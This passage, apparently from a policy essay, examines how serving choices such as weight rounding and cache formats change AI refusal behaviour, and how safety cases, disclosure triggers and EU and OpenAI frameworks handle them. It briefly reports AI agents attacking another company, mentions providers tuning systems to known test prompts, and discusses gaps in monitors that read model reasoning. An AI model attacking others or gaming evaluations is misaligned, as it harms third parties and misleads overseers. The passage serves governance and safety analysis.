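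Zhao also suggests ways to combine claims about several components. If two models vote on an answer and have robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6, a cautious rule gives the combination the lower score. That rule isn't always cautious for serving settings. If rounded weights alone preserve 95% of refusals and a rounded cache alone preserves 90%, the two together might preserve 86%, which is below the 90% the rule would give.

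Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that auditors need to test the components of an AI system in combination as well as separately, because one component can strengthen, weaken or cancel the effect of another. They list quantization among the many components between a model and its users, along with system prompts, moderation and memory.

The automated gate is the part of Zhao's scheme most useful to a host. Before each deployment, software compares the stored claims with a written policy and allows or blocks the deployment. Zhao demonstrates this with a prototype and one case study of a system that looks up documents before answering. This shows that a gate can enforce a policy, but the gate's decisions depend on the quality of the tests behind the claims.

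### Three triggers for disclosure and retesting

A gate also needs rules about which changes matter. Abraham and Bucknall, whose scorecard found no public way to link an evaluation to the model being served, propose three triggers. Each starts a different duty under European rules:

| Trigger | What sets it off | Resulting duty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety prompts, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, and possibly a new look at the model's classification under Article 25 |
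| Drift | A measurable change in behaviour across a large set of prompts, such as a shift in the meaning of answers or in how often they follow a required format | An update to the documentation under the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tool access, inference-compute budget or tokenizer | A logged disclosure within a fixed period |

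Abraham and Bucknall describe the numerical thresholds as illustrative and leave open which behaviours should count and how to calibrate the limits. They want to replace vague terms such as "material change" with measurable ones, so a regulator would have to set the thresholds before the proposed system could work.

The component trigger is the only one that applies before anyone has measured an effect. A host that edits a system prompt has to disclose the edit even if it seems harmless. Quantization, which rounds the model's weights, isn't on the component list. Abraham and Bucknall classify it elsewhere as a change to the model itself, alongside further training and distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one). Under the proposal as written, a host that quantizes a model therefore has a new duty only if the model's behaviour changes enough to set off the capability or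 drift trigger.

Whether the cache is covered is even less certain, because neither the component list nor the classification of changes names cache precision or eviction. A regulator could argue that they fall under the inference-compute budget, but that phrase more naturally means how much computation a model may spend on an answer. A simple amendment would add number formats and cache policy to the component list. The host would then have to log a switch from a 16-bit to an FP8 cache, whether or not it retested the model.

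The two behavioural triggers also depend heavily on the choice of prompts and measures. Short safety prompts would miss the effects of eviction in long conversations. A trigger based on the overall refusal rate would miss lost and gained refusals that cancel out, as they nearly did in Mistral-7B with a 4-bit cache.

Providers could also tune their systems to a known set of prompts while behaviour changed on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders access to private ones, which would reduce the problem but not eliminate it. They also propose legal protection for outsiders who benchmark a service in good faith, because two of their triggers depend on measurements that a provider's terms of service might otherwise forbid.

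### What policies and legal frameworks cover

European rules already impose duties that continue after a model's release. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the EU AI Act requires documentation and monitoring, and the Code of Practice adds measures on model documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall find that such frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly defining when a provider must disclose a change or re-evaluate the model.

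The European Commission's guidelines give an indicative compute threshold for a substantial modification. It applies mainly to fine-tuning and leaves out many changes made at deployment. A compute threshold would also be a poor way to detect rounding, because rounding a model's weights takes very little compute compared with training it. A provider that changes its cache format must therefore judge for itself whether the change is material.

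OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, explains how the company's practices align with the EU Code and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its risk assessment applies to covered models that the company has deployed externally, and in some cases internally. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its main internal policy on severe risks, rules out deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. Both rules apply to individual models, which raises the question of whether a rounded copy counts as the same model.

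OpenAI made safety cases a more explicit part of its plans in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful behaviour. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration because it considers them harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

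The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, and not internal or external deployment. They therefore create no duty concerning the configuration that customers use. Their procedures would still suit a safety case for a served model. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes three of them:

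- Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
- If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly found security flaw, the company immediately activates a plan to pause all affected runs.

A dissent report would be a good place to point out that a safety case lacks a step connecting the tested model to the served one. As a serving counterpart to the pause plan, the host would return to the last tested configuration when a new engine or cache format casts doubt on the case. This should usually disrupt less than stopping a training run, as long as the host has kept the old configuration available.

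OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. If a host changes the cache format after release, the model stays in the same stage, so that rule alone wouldn't require a review. The policies in METR's comparison also set times for evaluation, typically during training and before and after deployment. A fixed schedule can miss a configuration that a host introduces and withdraws between two evaluations.

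OpenAI also evaluates how well its monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's written reasoning, both during training and before deployment. Cache eviction could affect this safeguard because the monitor reads the complete text, while the model may have lost access to the part that contained a restriction. If evaluators tested the monitor with a full cache, they would need to check that it still works when the model's cache no longer matches its written reasoning. This possible failure is inferred from how eviction works, and no experiment covered here has tested it.

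Outside assessors may be better placed to find such gaps. The blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, these organisations can receive model checkpoints, source code, evaluation data and access to monitoring systems. Apollo will assess four claims, including that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards. Goodfire's interpretability researchers will analyse the models' internals.

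These assessors could record the configuration behind every finding, which outsiders usually can't do. But the first assessments focus on training and internal use. If a finding from them is later used to support a claim about the public service, someone will have to show that it also holds in the public configuration.

### Objections to the wider scope

Many engineers would object that requiring a safety review for every software upgrade would stall routine work. Zhao accepts a version of this concern, and considers a multi-year, document-based certification process unworkable for teams that deploy new models weekly or even daily. Traditional safety cases assume that a system changes rarely and that people have time to approve each change.

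The best reply is that most changes wouldn't need a human review. If the safety case covers a tested range of settings, engineers can change settings within that range without review, and an automated gate can test any outside it. At the speed of the cache-rounding experiments, 300 short requests to a small model take about 15 minutes on one GPU. Abraham and Bucknall add that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes, although they don't claim that the risks are the same. The reply is much less convincing for long agent tests and interpretability findings, where a recheck may take days of expert work. Providers would have to reserve those rechecks for larger changes.

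A related objection is that configurations change too often for any document to keep up. Frequent changes do make written approvals impractical, but they also make automatic records more useful, because nobody can remember which of fifty settings was active when a problem began. Anthropic's trouble with overlapping changes to Claude Code is an example.

Frequent testing produces false alarms, about 18 a year for a host that tests one harmless change a day at the 5% significance level. Repeating each failed test cuts that to about one a year but also lets some small, real losses pass. The host should periodically compare the current system with the original reference. Otherwise, a hundred changes that each remove 0.1% of refusals could together remove almost 10% without setting off an alarm.

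The most serious objection is that comparing number formats could take time from more important tests. Fine-tuning damaged Duan's probes far more often than quantization did, and many of the gravest recent failures had little to do with number formats. For example, OpenAI's September guidelines came after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the remedies concern training, containment and monitoring. An evaluation team would be making a mistake if it spent its time comparing 8-bit formats while a new fine-tuned model went untested.

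This argument is a good reason for a team with only a week to test the fine-tuned model first, but a weaker reason to leave the served configuration out of the safety case. A team that has to retest a model after fine-tuning can run the test in the served configuration, usually with little extra work, and the result will then cover both changes. The same run record can identify the new weights and the new cache format. Extra tests of serving settings make sense where experiments have found large effects, such as with aggressive cache eviction, unfamiliar 4-bit formats or a new chat template, while tests of ordinary 8-bit weights can come later.

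### Open-weight models

All these proposals work best when one company trains the model, writes the safety case and runs the service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights and other companies decide how to serve them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) asks developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, but excludes downstream companies that build products on those systems. It counts designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards as development, and releasing a system to users as deployment. A host that only rounds another company's weights does not clearly fit either group of companies.

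Abraham and Bucknall apply their triggers mainly to hosted services and leave open-weight models to future work. Neumann and Singh point out that publishing the weights doesn't make the rest of a system visible. Each company usually sees only the components it manages, so an application builder may not know that its host has changed the cache format.

One proposal illustrates the danger with a workplace mental-health chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed. A company database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the situation as a crisis, and an open-weight model writes a crisis response. The system then files a formal report about what may have been a moment of stress. No company has seen the whole chain, and the host of the open-weight model could change the model's behaviour again by rounding the weights or changing the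 template.

One workable arrangement would divide the claim among the developer, the host and the application builder. The developer could state that the model answers at most 1% of a certain kind of request if the host uses 8-bit or 16-bit weights, the published chat template and no eviction. The host would then state, with evidence, that it stays within those limits. An application builder who adds a system prompt or a document search would test the complete application. Without the host's statement, the developer's claim may still be true, but it doesn't support any conclusion about how the model behaves for that host's users.

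The developer could help hosts by publishing tested 8-bit and 4-bit versions, along with the test requests and sampled answers. Hosts would then have less reason to make their own versions, and could compare their models' answers with the developer's before launch. They could not be forced to do this without a contract or a law, and the arrangement would not cover people who quantize a model on their own laptops.

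Deliberate misuse requires a different argument. Someone who wants dangerous help from an open-weight model can pick the configuration that refuses least, or retrain the model to stop refusing. A safety case for releasing the weights therefore can't rely on refusals to prevent deliberate misuse. In Clymer and colleagues' terms, it needs an argument that the model is unable to cause the harm, based on tests of the most capable configuration a determined user could build.

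Refusals still protect people who didn't choose the configuration and may not know it exists. For example, an employee using a workplace chatbot doesn't control how the host stores the model's weights or cache. The host controls these settings and can run the refusal test on the system the employee will use.
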